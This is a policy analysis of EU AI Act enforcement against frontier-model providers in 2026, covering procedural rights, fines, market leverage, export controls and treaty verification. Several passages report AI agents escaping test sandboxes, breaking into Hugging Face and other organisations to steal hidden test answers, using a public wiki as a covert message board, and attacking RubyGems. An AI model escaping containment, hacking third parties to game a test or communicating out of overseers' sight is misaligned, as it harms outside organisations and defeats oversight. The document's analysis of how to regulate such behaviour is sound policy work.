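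The Commission adopted the procedural rules for models on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they entered into force on 10 August, just over a week after the enforcement powers began. A second set of rules, published in draft on 12 October, concerns only AI systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt it by the end of the year. It was still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information.

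### The provider's protections

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general law on product checks, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page shows. According to Orrick, the main one is the right to be heard before the authority decides, except in an emergency. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, up from 14 in the March draft. The response can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence.

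After receiving the findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission then gives it the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full documents, and they must not share them with the provider. This matters because the file may contain secrets from a competitor or a business customer that complained. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outside advisers.

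Companies and individuals who submit documents can mark what they consider confidential, but the Commission can require them to justify each claim. If it still intends to disclose something, it must give them a week to object. If they object, it can order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before releasing the information. An international body would find this harder to arrange, because governments might regard the same documents as military secrets and would be unlikely to let an outside official decide when to release them.

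The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years start when it ends. Most investigative steps, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restart the period. Suppose a provider ends an infringement in March 2027. The Commission would normally have until March 2032 to fine it, but a request for documents in January 2031 would extend this to January 2036. Further steps could extend it to March 2037 at the latest, ten years after the infringement ended, although time spent in court does not count toward the ten years. Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the fine.

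Such long periods let a regulator punish misconduct even if the evidence emerges late. But they would do little to reassure a rival government that fears a secret training run, because several new generations of models could appear before the Commission imposed a fine.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review the Commission's decisions. For most decisions, it examines only whether they were lawful. For fines, it has "unlimited jurisdiction", which means it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

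## What did the first four months of enforcement show?

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and in the first four months it used only one of them, the formal request for information. By 6 December, no order, fine or model evaluation under Article 92 had become public. In its requests, the Commission asked about copyright, safety practices and a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by running programs and using the internet) had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents became the first real test of the regime and exposed a dispute over whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

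### The incidents and how the Commission learned of them

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped from a test environment. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking.

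Anthropic then searched its own records and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, says that Anthropic began a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found six problematic ones, the earliest from April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model.

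If the April date is right, Anthropic took about three months to notice that incident, and it looked only because of OpenAI's disclosure. The Code's reporting deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so a company could follow the Code and still report a break-in months after it happened. An international body that relied on company reports would have the same problem.

Companies report incidents to the Commission's AI Office and not to the European Parliament, so the Commission can learn of an incident first. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead on AI, complained about the Hugging Face attack that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. States that set up an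 international body would have to decide which member states it must inform of an incident, and how quickly.

Two more incidents became public in September. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when. Without the filing date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company met the Code's deadline.

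On 11 September, researchers described an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software for the programming language Ruby.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | When the Commission learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Summer 2026 | July, when OpenAI disclosed it | Before the disclosure, according to Commission officials |
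| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April, according to the unsigned article | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it | Before the disclosure, according to Commission officials |
| OpenAI agents use the Graz wiki | Weeks or more before September | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | By 7 September; the Commission would not give the date |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems | May 2026 | 11 September, when researchers published their findings | Unclear |

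Company reporting seems to have worked for the two July disclosures, at least once the companies knew what had happened. The RubyGems case is less reassuring because the public learned of it from outside researchers four months later.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. That date is consistent with an interview two days later, in which Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

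Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, including how they protect the buildings and machines that hold it. It asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

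The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, and the Commission must issue a formal decision to compel a reply. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request before fining a company for not answering. Article 101 does not require the second request, but the Commission may prefer to send one because a court would probably view a fine more favorably if it followed a clear warning.

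It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received any of the first requests. In August, Virkkunen declined to name any companies and said that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. In September, Regnier said that the requests had gone mainly to companies without such informal contact, Cornelißen reports. The Commission also said that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may well not have received one.

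Virkkunen's later remarks suggest otherwise. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 9 October she told the Scientific Panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. But that description could also fit Google or a Chinese developer.

Both companies had received requests by mid-October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from them about the cyberattacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation. According to Euronews, the AI Office had first examined documents the companies supplied voluntarily and judged them insufficient.

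The AI Office thus tried informal talks first, as it had planned, but they were slow. If the requests about the incidents went out in October, it spent more than two months on voluntary exchanges after OpenAI's disclosure. By then OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

### The November questions and what may follow

The Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself. The panel then contributed questions for the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every time their models had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

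Business AM's *Europese Commissie vraagt Anthropic en OpenAI om uitleg over veiligheidsproblemen* (2026) reported on 10 November that the Commission had sought further explanations from Anthropic and OpenAI. Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the new questions also concerned reports that frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Asking for all instances was sensible because it obliges each company to search its records for incidents that nobody outside has noticed. Leaving one out could bring a fine, but that threat only works if someone might later discover the omission. Outside researchers did so with RubyGems, where the attack left traces on someone else's computers. A breach that never left the company's own network would be much easier to hide.

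OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by early December. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

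Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In November, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal of models from the market. Regnier had already told journalists on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

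Four months without a fine is weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to impose one. Its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, took two years from the opening of proceedings in December 2023 to a fine. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic are modest evidence that leading American developers will answer the Commission's questions. But answering questions is a much smaller concession than giving testers a model's weights or withdrawing a profitable product. Nobody yet knows whether developers would accept demands like these or fight them in court.

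### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Legal experts quoted by Euronews doubted that the Act covers the summer incidents, because both happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. The exclusion lets developers experiment without first meeting all the requirements for a finished product.

The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Commissioner Virkkunen defended the existing rules on 9 October as sufficient for dealing with rogue agents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's text partly supports this view, since Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models, as well as from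 their release and use.

The answer probably depends on whether the model was already on the EU market when the test took place. If it was, the Commission has a much stronger argument, because Article 2(8) covers only activities before a model reaches the market. A company might reply that it was testing a new, unreleased version. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model and its provider's later changes to it as one model, although a court could disagree.

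This argument may apply to some of the models in the summer incidents. Developers were comparing Sol with its rivals on a public leaderboard in July, so OpenAI had evidently released it by then. But OpenAI may have run the test before the release, in which case the exclusion could apply.

The lawyers' argument is stronger for a model that the company plans to release but has not yet released, because testing such a model is exactly what Article 2(8) describes. The Commission would have to rely on the word "development" in Article 55 and on duties that begin before release, such as notification.

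A court could reconcile the two provisions by holding that the Commission cannot regulate the test itself, but that a company must be able to show, once its model is on the market, that it properly assessed the risks that arose during development. The Commission could then fine a company that ignored an escape during testing, but only after release. It could not order a developer to stop a dangerous test or use a more secure environment.

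The Commission might also argue that a model breaking into a real company's servers falls under the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines this kind of testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI meant to keep its models inside the test environment, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly.

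The exclusion is narrower than its purpose suggests in at least one respect. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics may fall under the Act when they publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, despite the commitment in the law's preamble not to interfere with scientific research. This supports the Commission's view of when the exclusion ends, but it does not apply to a model that has never left the developer's computers.

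The Commission also faces a timing problem, because it had no power to impose fines until 2 August 2026. The four incidents in the table, and perhaps others, began or may have begun before that date. A company could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for conduct that ended before the power to fine existed. The Commission would have a stronger case if a company had failed to correct its risk assessment since August or had given a misleading answer to one of the requests.

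Only the Court of Justice can settle these questions, and a case may take years to reach it. States drafting a treaty could avoid the dispute by stating that its safety rules apply during training and testing. They would also need to let inspectors act at that stage, since checking compliance only after release would not have prevented any of these break-ins.

### Models used only inside a company

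The Commission's case is weakest for a model that a company never intends to release, because most duties in Chapter V depend on placing a model on the EU market. The internal research model in Anthropic's review might be one, but the unsigned article does not say whether Anthropic planned to release it.

Recital 97, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, says that the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. All three conditions must hold, so some internal uses might bring a model under the Act.

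Suppose a developer keeps its best model to itself and uses it to write most of the code for its next public chatbot. The Commission could argue that this work is essential for providing the chatbot. The developer could answer that its engineers would have managed without the model, only more slowly. If the internal model broke into a European hospital's network and copied patient records, it would clearly affect people's rights. But the developer would have had no duty to assess that risk beforehand unless the Act already applied for another reason.

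Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. A developer in California could point out that it never placed the internal model on the EU market, and that recital 97 cannot change this.

The November questions could force the Commission to take a position in the dispute, because it asked about every instance of a model breaching containment. A company that considers its internal models outside the Act might leave them out of its answer. The Commission would then have to decide whether the answer was incomplete and whether it was prepared to defend that view in court.

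For an international agreement, this gap matters more than the uncertainty about pre-release tests, because a government would worry at least as much about a rival's secret model as about one that anyone can buy.

### Staff and access to models

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in late July, according to The Next Web. Virkkunen said in June that the AI safety unit had over 40, but the two figures may count different groups. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several parties warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks.

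On 31 July, the Commission presented an expansion of the AI Office, with 38 more people to monitor AI companies (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). If all of them joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 staff, but McNeil does not say where they would work or when they would start. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030.

Even 74 people would be a small team for this work. The August requests alone went to more than 30 companies, and staff must read the answers, check them against each company's other documents and decide what to ask next. The same people may also have to test models, review incident reports and prepare cases that can withstand a legal challenge from a large company. Sending requests takes relatively little work, so four months of them are little evidence of whether the AI Office could run several evaluations at once.

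The Scientific Panel adds expertise, but its members have other jobs, most of them at universities. The European Commission appointed the 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They first met in person on 23 November, when they were still setting priorities for their work on evaluations and on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing.

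Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which had drawn attention for its ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. The EU asked for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. The Commission has since promised a plan for more orderly access.

Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. ENISA is separate from the AI Office but supports the Commission on cybersecurity. Its tests could give the Commission technical evidence about two of the most important models without leaving all the work to the AI Office's staff.

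ENISA's access is weaker evidence that the AI Office's new powers work. Agence Europe reported in June that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, before the Commission could compel it. Anthropic may have made the offer partly because it knew access would become mandatory in August. But a company that grants access voluntarily can usually negotiate which version outsiders test and how closely they can examine it. Under Article 92, the Commission would set those terms itself.

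## How far does compliance depend on access to the EU market?

Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, a developer in California or Hangzhou must comply only for models that it places on the EU market. Placing a model on the market is easy. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists several ways to do so, including offering the model through an API, putting it in a phone app, and uploading it to a public repository.

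A developer may also enter the market through someone else's product. If it supplies a model to a Japanese company that builds it into a product for European customers, the developer normally counts as the model's provider. If the developer clearly excludes such use, the Japanese company becomes the provider instead. A developer can therefore stay outside the Act if it turns away European customers and makes the companies it supplies do the same.

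If a provider stays in the EU and breaks the rules, the Commission can, as a last resort, order its model off the EU market. How much this threatens a company depends on how much its European business is worth. Fines also depend on that business, though less directly, because the Commission can collect them from a company with offices or bank accounts in Europe, but American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties.

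### The Brussels effect and its conditions

Companies that change a product to satisfy the EU often sell the changed product everywhere, because that is cheaper than making two versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Sometimes those companies then ask their own governments to adopt the EU rules, so that local competitors face the same costs. Bradford distinguishes the effect from treaties and from coercion by threats or sanctions. It therefore appeals to people who want global AI rules without waiting for the United States and China to agree on them.

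Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions for the Brussels Effect. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, and companies must find it impractical to keep separate versions of their product. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of this theory to the draft AI Act. They expected some effect on large general-purpose models, but wrote before ChatGPT was released and before the Act had a chapter on such models.

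Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU had at least 15 percent of the world AI market, based on its share of world output. Two other methods gave higher figures. Europe accounted for about 20 percent of AI spending in 2021, and the Commission put the EU's share of the AI market at 22 percent by assuming that it matched the EU's share of the software market. These estimates are old for such a fast-growing industry. The EU's share of the whole market also matters less than each company's own sales there. Bradford gives the example of an EU law on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars, which had little effect on American carmakers because they sold almost no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese carmakers, which sold many, adapted.

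Enforcement requires both legal powers and the staff to use them. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows fines of up to 4 percent of turnover. Many of the largest American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, but a 2021 report that Siegmann and Anderljung cite found that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland's regulator remained unresolved. Chapter V of the AI Act avoids this bottleneck by giving the Commission sole responsibility, though the AI Office is small for its task.

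The condition about strictness works only if companies can satisfy every government by following the strictest rules. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than the United States, which still seems right for the safety duties in Chapter V. But in June 2026 the US government put tighter limits on who could use two models than the EU ever has. If the EU orders a company to give European testers access and the US forbids it to serve foreigners, the company cannot resolve the conflict by following the stricter rule.

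Frontier models meet the condition about movement well, because the Act's duties depend on where a developer's customers are. A developer that moves its laboratory from Paris to Texas is still bound by the Act if it sells to Europeans, and the EU's 450 million residents will not move abroad for access to a better model. Business customers can move somewhat more easily. An international body that regulated training itself would be in a weaker position, because a developer could move its next training run to a country outside the agreement.

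### Which duties spread abroad?

The last condition, whether companies can keep separate versions, differs from one duty to another. Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profit a company makes outside the EU with one version and with two. It will sell the EU version everywhere if:

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the company's revenue from selling the EU version outside the EU, and V₁ is the part of its EU compliance cost that grows with those sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate version that ignores EU rules. F is the fixed cost of making that version comply with other countries' laws, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions.

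For a frontier model, the cost of making a separate version for the EU depends mostly on how early in development the versions have to diverge. Suppose having separate versions would bring in €200 million more a year outside the EU, with other costs equal. If the second version required its own €500 million training run, the company would sell one version everywhere. If it required only a €5 million filter, the company would make both. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

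Many of the duties for models with systemic risk are hard to limit to one region. If a developer secures a model's weights against theft for its European customers, everyone else benefits too, and a risk assessment done for EU regulators covers the same model that Americans use. But a company can easily vary filters, warning labels and release dates by region, since it can usually tell roughly where a customer is from their IP address.

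A developer can also easily confine a model's withdrawal to Europe. If the Commission ordered a model off the EU market because it helped amateurs break into computer networks, the developer could keep selling it in America, where someone could still use it to attack a European hospital. Even where companies apply EU duties worldwide, a rival government gains little assurance, because this "Brussels effect" gives no one outside the EU a right to check compliance.

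### A worked example

The provider in the earlier example, with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Suppose it earns 20 percent of its turnover in the EU, at a profit margin of 30 percent:

Annual EU profit = €20 billion × 0.20 × 0.30 = €1.2 billion

This is twice the maximum fine. The result changes quickly as the EU share falls.

| Share of turnover from the EU | EU revenue | EU profit at a 30% margin | EU profit relative to the maximum fine |
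|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €4 billion | €1.2 billion | Twice as large |
| 10% | €2 billion | €600 million | Equal |
| 1% | €200 million | €60 million | One tenth |

For a company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine equals a year's EU profit when the EU share of turnover multiplied by the profit margin is 3 percent. With a thinner margin, the EU share must be larger for the two to be equal.

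A company that complies pays no fine, but it still has to weigh the cost of compliance. If that cost is €100 million a year, the company with a 20 percent share would keep €1.1 billion a year by complying, which is far better than leaving. The company with a 1 percent share would lose €40 million a year by complying and may prefer to leave.

Either company could also stay and break the rules. If it sees a 10 percent chance each year of the maximum fine, the expected cost is €60 million. That is less than the €100 million it would save on compliance, so the fine alone would not deter it. A 10 percent chance of also losing a year's access to the EU market adds €120 million for the company with large European sales, which makes complying cheaper. For the company with small sales it adds only €6 million, but the expected penalty of €66 million is slightly more than its whole EU profit, so it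 has little reason to stay, whether or not it complies.

Because the fine depends on worldwide turnover, the Commission can fine a company many times its European profit. This makes violations riskier for companies that stay in the EU market, but also gives companies with few European customers another reason to keep out of it.

The calculation leaves out several reasons to stay. A company that quits Europe may damage its reputation elsewhere, and Siegmann and Anderljung note that some buyers outside the EU treat compliance with EU rules as a sign of quality. Leaving may also mean closing offices and dismissing staff, and a multinational customer may cancel its whole contract if its European employees cannot use the model. The 30 percent margin probably understates the loss, because leaving would not recover the money already spent on training. Siegmann and Anderljung also cite a forecast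 that European AI spending would rise by 27 percent a year. An EU profit of €60 million growing at that rate would reach about €156 million after four years.

### Products withheld from the EU

Companies can usually withhold a product from the EU without leaving the market. In 2024, Meta withheld new multimodal Llama models from the EU, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Apple delayed a set of AI features on European iPhones for months, blaming the Digital Markets Act. The duties in Chapter V did not yet apply, so neither case tests them directly. But both companies held back a product at little cost and kept earning money from the rest of their European business.

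It is hard to know how often this happens with frontier models. Cornelißen reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

A company that delays its EU release can also delay its model report to the AI Office, because the Code ties the reporting deadline to the EU release. If the company launches in America six months earlier, it can report six months after that launch. An international body could avoid this problem by tying the deadline to the first release anywhere.

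### Refusing to sign the Code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, and it is still the most prominent developer that has not signed. It kept its access to the EU market, though Christoph expects it to face heavier scrutiny. Meta earns a great deal from advertising in Europe, so its refusal is weak evidence that it would leave the market to avoid binding rules. The refusal is better evidence that market access does not make companies accept measures that the law leaves optional. A treaty body that relied on a voluntary code for its safety measures should expect some important developers to refuse to sign.

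### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, weaken the EU's leverage further. The Act applies to a developer that uploads such a model to a public repository, but a developer that gives its model away may have no European revenue to lose.

The developer could instead publish the model under a licence that excludes the EU. A European company that ignored the licence and built the model into a product would then be the provider. The Commission would have real power over that company, but the company might know too little about how the original developer trained and tested the model to answer the Commission's questions.

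### Chinese developers

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Brussels effect was less likely to reach Chinese companies. Most of the dominant ones did little business abroad, and those that did often already had separate products for foreign markets, as ByteDance does with TikTok. Since then, Chinese developers have released strong open-weight models that Europeans can use without paying the developer. DeepSeek probably has little EU business to lose. Alibaba has more, because it also owns AliExpress, a shopping site with many European customers.

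EU rules could still influence China if Chinese lawmakers copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that Chinese lawmakers have often borrowed from the EU, for instance in a 2021 law that gives citizens GDPR-like protections against private companies, but they doubt that Beijing would place similar limits on its own use of AI. If China did copy Chapter V, Chinese officials would check compliance, which would not reassure Washington.

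### American pressure on the EU

President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Tariffs would fall on European exporters unrelated to AI, such as carmakers. The Commission must therefore consider that removing an American model from the market might cost Europe much more than it costs the developer.

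The Commission still sent its first formal requests to model providers a few weeks after the threat. But requests take little effort and provoke little anger. The US government has also negotiated ways around EU rules before. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the Safe Harbor Agreement, which helped American companies avoid some EU data protection requirements. An AI dispute could end in a similar compromise, with lighter duties for American providers than the text of the Act suggests.

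### When the host state cuts off supply

The EU can threaten to exclude a model only if the developer is free to sell it there. On 12 June 2026, the US government showed that it can block such sales within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company that day to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, and the more capable Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

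Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used its national security export controls. Under these controls, sharing technology with a foreigner in California can count as an export, which explains why the order also applied inside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that evening, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure it complied. Its other models stayed online. Companies can separate customers by location fairly easily, but checking nationality is much harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they now needed controls to check nationality.

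The letter did not describe the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that the technique it saw had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Access began to return on 1 July. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit abuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Lutnick's letter, the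 government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

The US government obtained security commitments in 18 days, while the EU had spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. The comparison is not exact, because the two wanted different things and the Commission had no enforcement powers yet. But a host state can threaten a developer's entire business, including its staff and domestic sales, whereas the EU can threaten only the European part.

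The order was not aimed at the EU, and nothing suggests that the US government meant it as a reply to European regulation. Using export controls this way would also hurt a government's own industry, since Anthropic lost its American customers for the two models too. But the episode shows that the United States has the legal means to cut Europe off from American models, and that at least one leading developer complied immediately.

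The order's wording could be a problem for an international inspectorate, because European testers are foreign nationals and Anthropic's account mentions no exception for regulators. A treaty that relied on foreign inspectors would have to require each host state to exempt them from its export controls. Otherwise, a government could block an inspection by declaring the model a matter of national security.

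### Joint market conditions

An international body has no market of its own, but its member states could agree to admit only models whose developers cooperate with it. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that the EU and the United States together account for more than half of AI spending. If the provider in the worked example earned half its turnover in member states, exclusion would cost it €3 billion a year in profit instead of €1.2 billion. Governments already accept each other's product checks in some areas. New Zealand, for example, admits products that carry the EU's CE mark.

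Joint conditions might also address a complaint about the Brussels effect. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, sides with critics who accuse the EU of using market access to impose its rules on countries that had no say in them. If an international body set the conditions, its members would at least have a vote on them.

A joint condition on market access depends on every member enforcing it, including against its own companies. A government whose economy depends on a particular model would be tempted to make an exception, and other exceptions would follow. A developer that earns nearly all its money in a large country outside the agreement could ignore the condition. Joint conditions, like the EU's rules, also do not cover models that developers never release.

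### Chips and cloud services

Control over computing power could reach those models, because a developer needs chips whether or not it plans to sell anything. Unusually few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. These companies' governments could block sales to any country or company that shut out inspectors. The United States already has the legal tools to do this and has used them since 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

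Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could apply a similar condition and enforce it faster, because they can suspend a customer the same day, while a chip stays useful for years after it is sold.

But a few governments and companies control these levers, and an international body could use them only with their consent. The United States is unlikely to cut off its own laboratories at an international inspector's request. Smugglers can get around export controls, and large developers own data centres that no cloud company can switch off. China also makes its own AI chips, and a long embargo gives it more reason to improve them. The threat is probably strongest against middle-sized countries that import all their chips and weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

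### Finance and procurement

States could instead require banks and investors to fund only developers that accept inspection. Frontier training is expensive, so losing outside funding could hurt developers. But Bradford's theory suggests that this requirement would be less effective, because capital moves much more easily than consumers do. She argues that if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could move their business to financial centres elsewhere. She also notes a dispute about whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a strict American law on corporate governance, raised standards worldwide or drove foreign companies away from US stock exchanges. A developer that was denied funding in London or New York might find it in a country outside the agreement, and the largest technology companies can pay for much of their training from their own profits.

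Conditions on government purchasing are harder to escape, because government customers do not relocate. If public customers in member states provided 5 percent of the €20 billion provider's turnover, losing them would reduce its profit by €300 million a year at the same margin. Governments can also write conditions into contracts without waiting for a new treaty. But many developers sell little to governments, and officials are often reluctant to exclude domestic suppliers because they prefer them for sensitive work. Neither market access nor purchasing conditions would put pressure on a military laboratory that its own government funds and supplies.

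## How does verifying a state differ from supervising a company?

Nobody has the kind of authority over the United States or China that the Commission has over a company. A state can refuse inspections, declare its work a military secret, order its companies to keep quiet, and use its intelligence services to hide a programme. These differences determine how much of the EU design an international body could use.

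### Consent and withdrawal

Treaty inspectors can go only where a state has agreed to let them, and governments bargain hard over access. In early 1963, during negotiations for a ban on all nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on this or on several other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A negotiation over AI could likewise end with limits only on what is easy to check.

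Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The IAEA gets wider access only in states that also join the Additional Protocol, which is optional. A 2023 resolution of the IAEA's member states, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, calls joining it "the sovereign decision of any State". The Protocol was in force in 144 states by June 2025, according to the IAEA.

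The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises could choose which parts of the Additional Protocol to accept. The United States accepted all its measures, but China and Russia accepted only those that concern their dealings with states without nuclear weapons, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. An AI treaty would probably face a worse version of this problem, because the powers most free to refuse checks would also be the ones that most needed them.

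A state can also withdraw its consent. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025). After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran passed a law that put "undue conditions" on its cooperation with inspectors, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025). It still keeps them out of the bombed sites. This November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran's stockpile includes 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The IAEA should normally verify such material every month but has been unable to for 17 months.

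Iran has not left the NPT, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) states that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. But IAEA inspectors cannot enter without Iran's permission. The European Commission, by contrast, could fine a company that refused access to a model.

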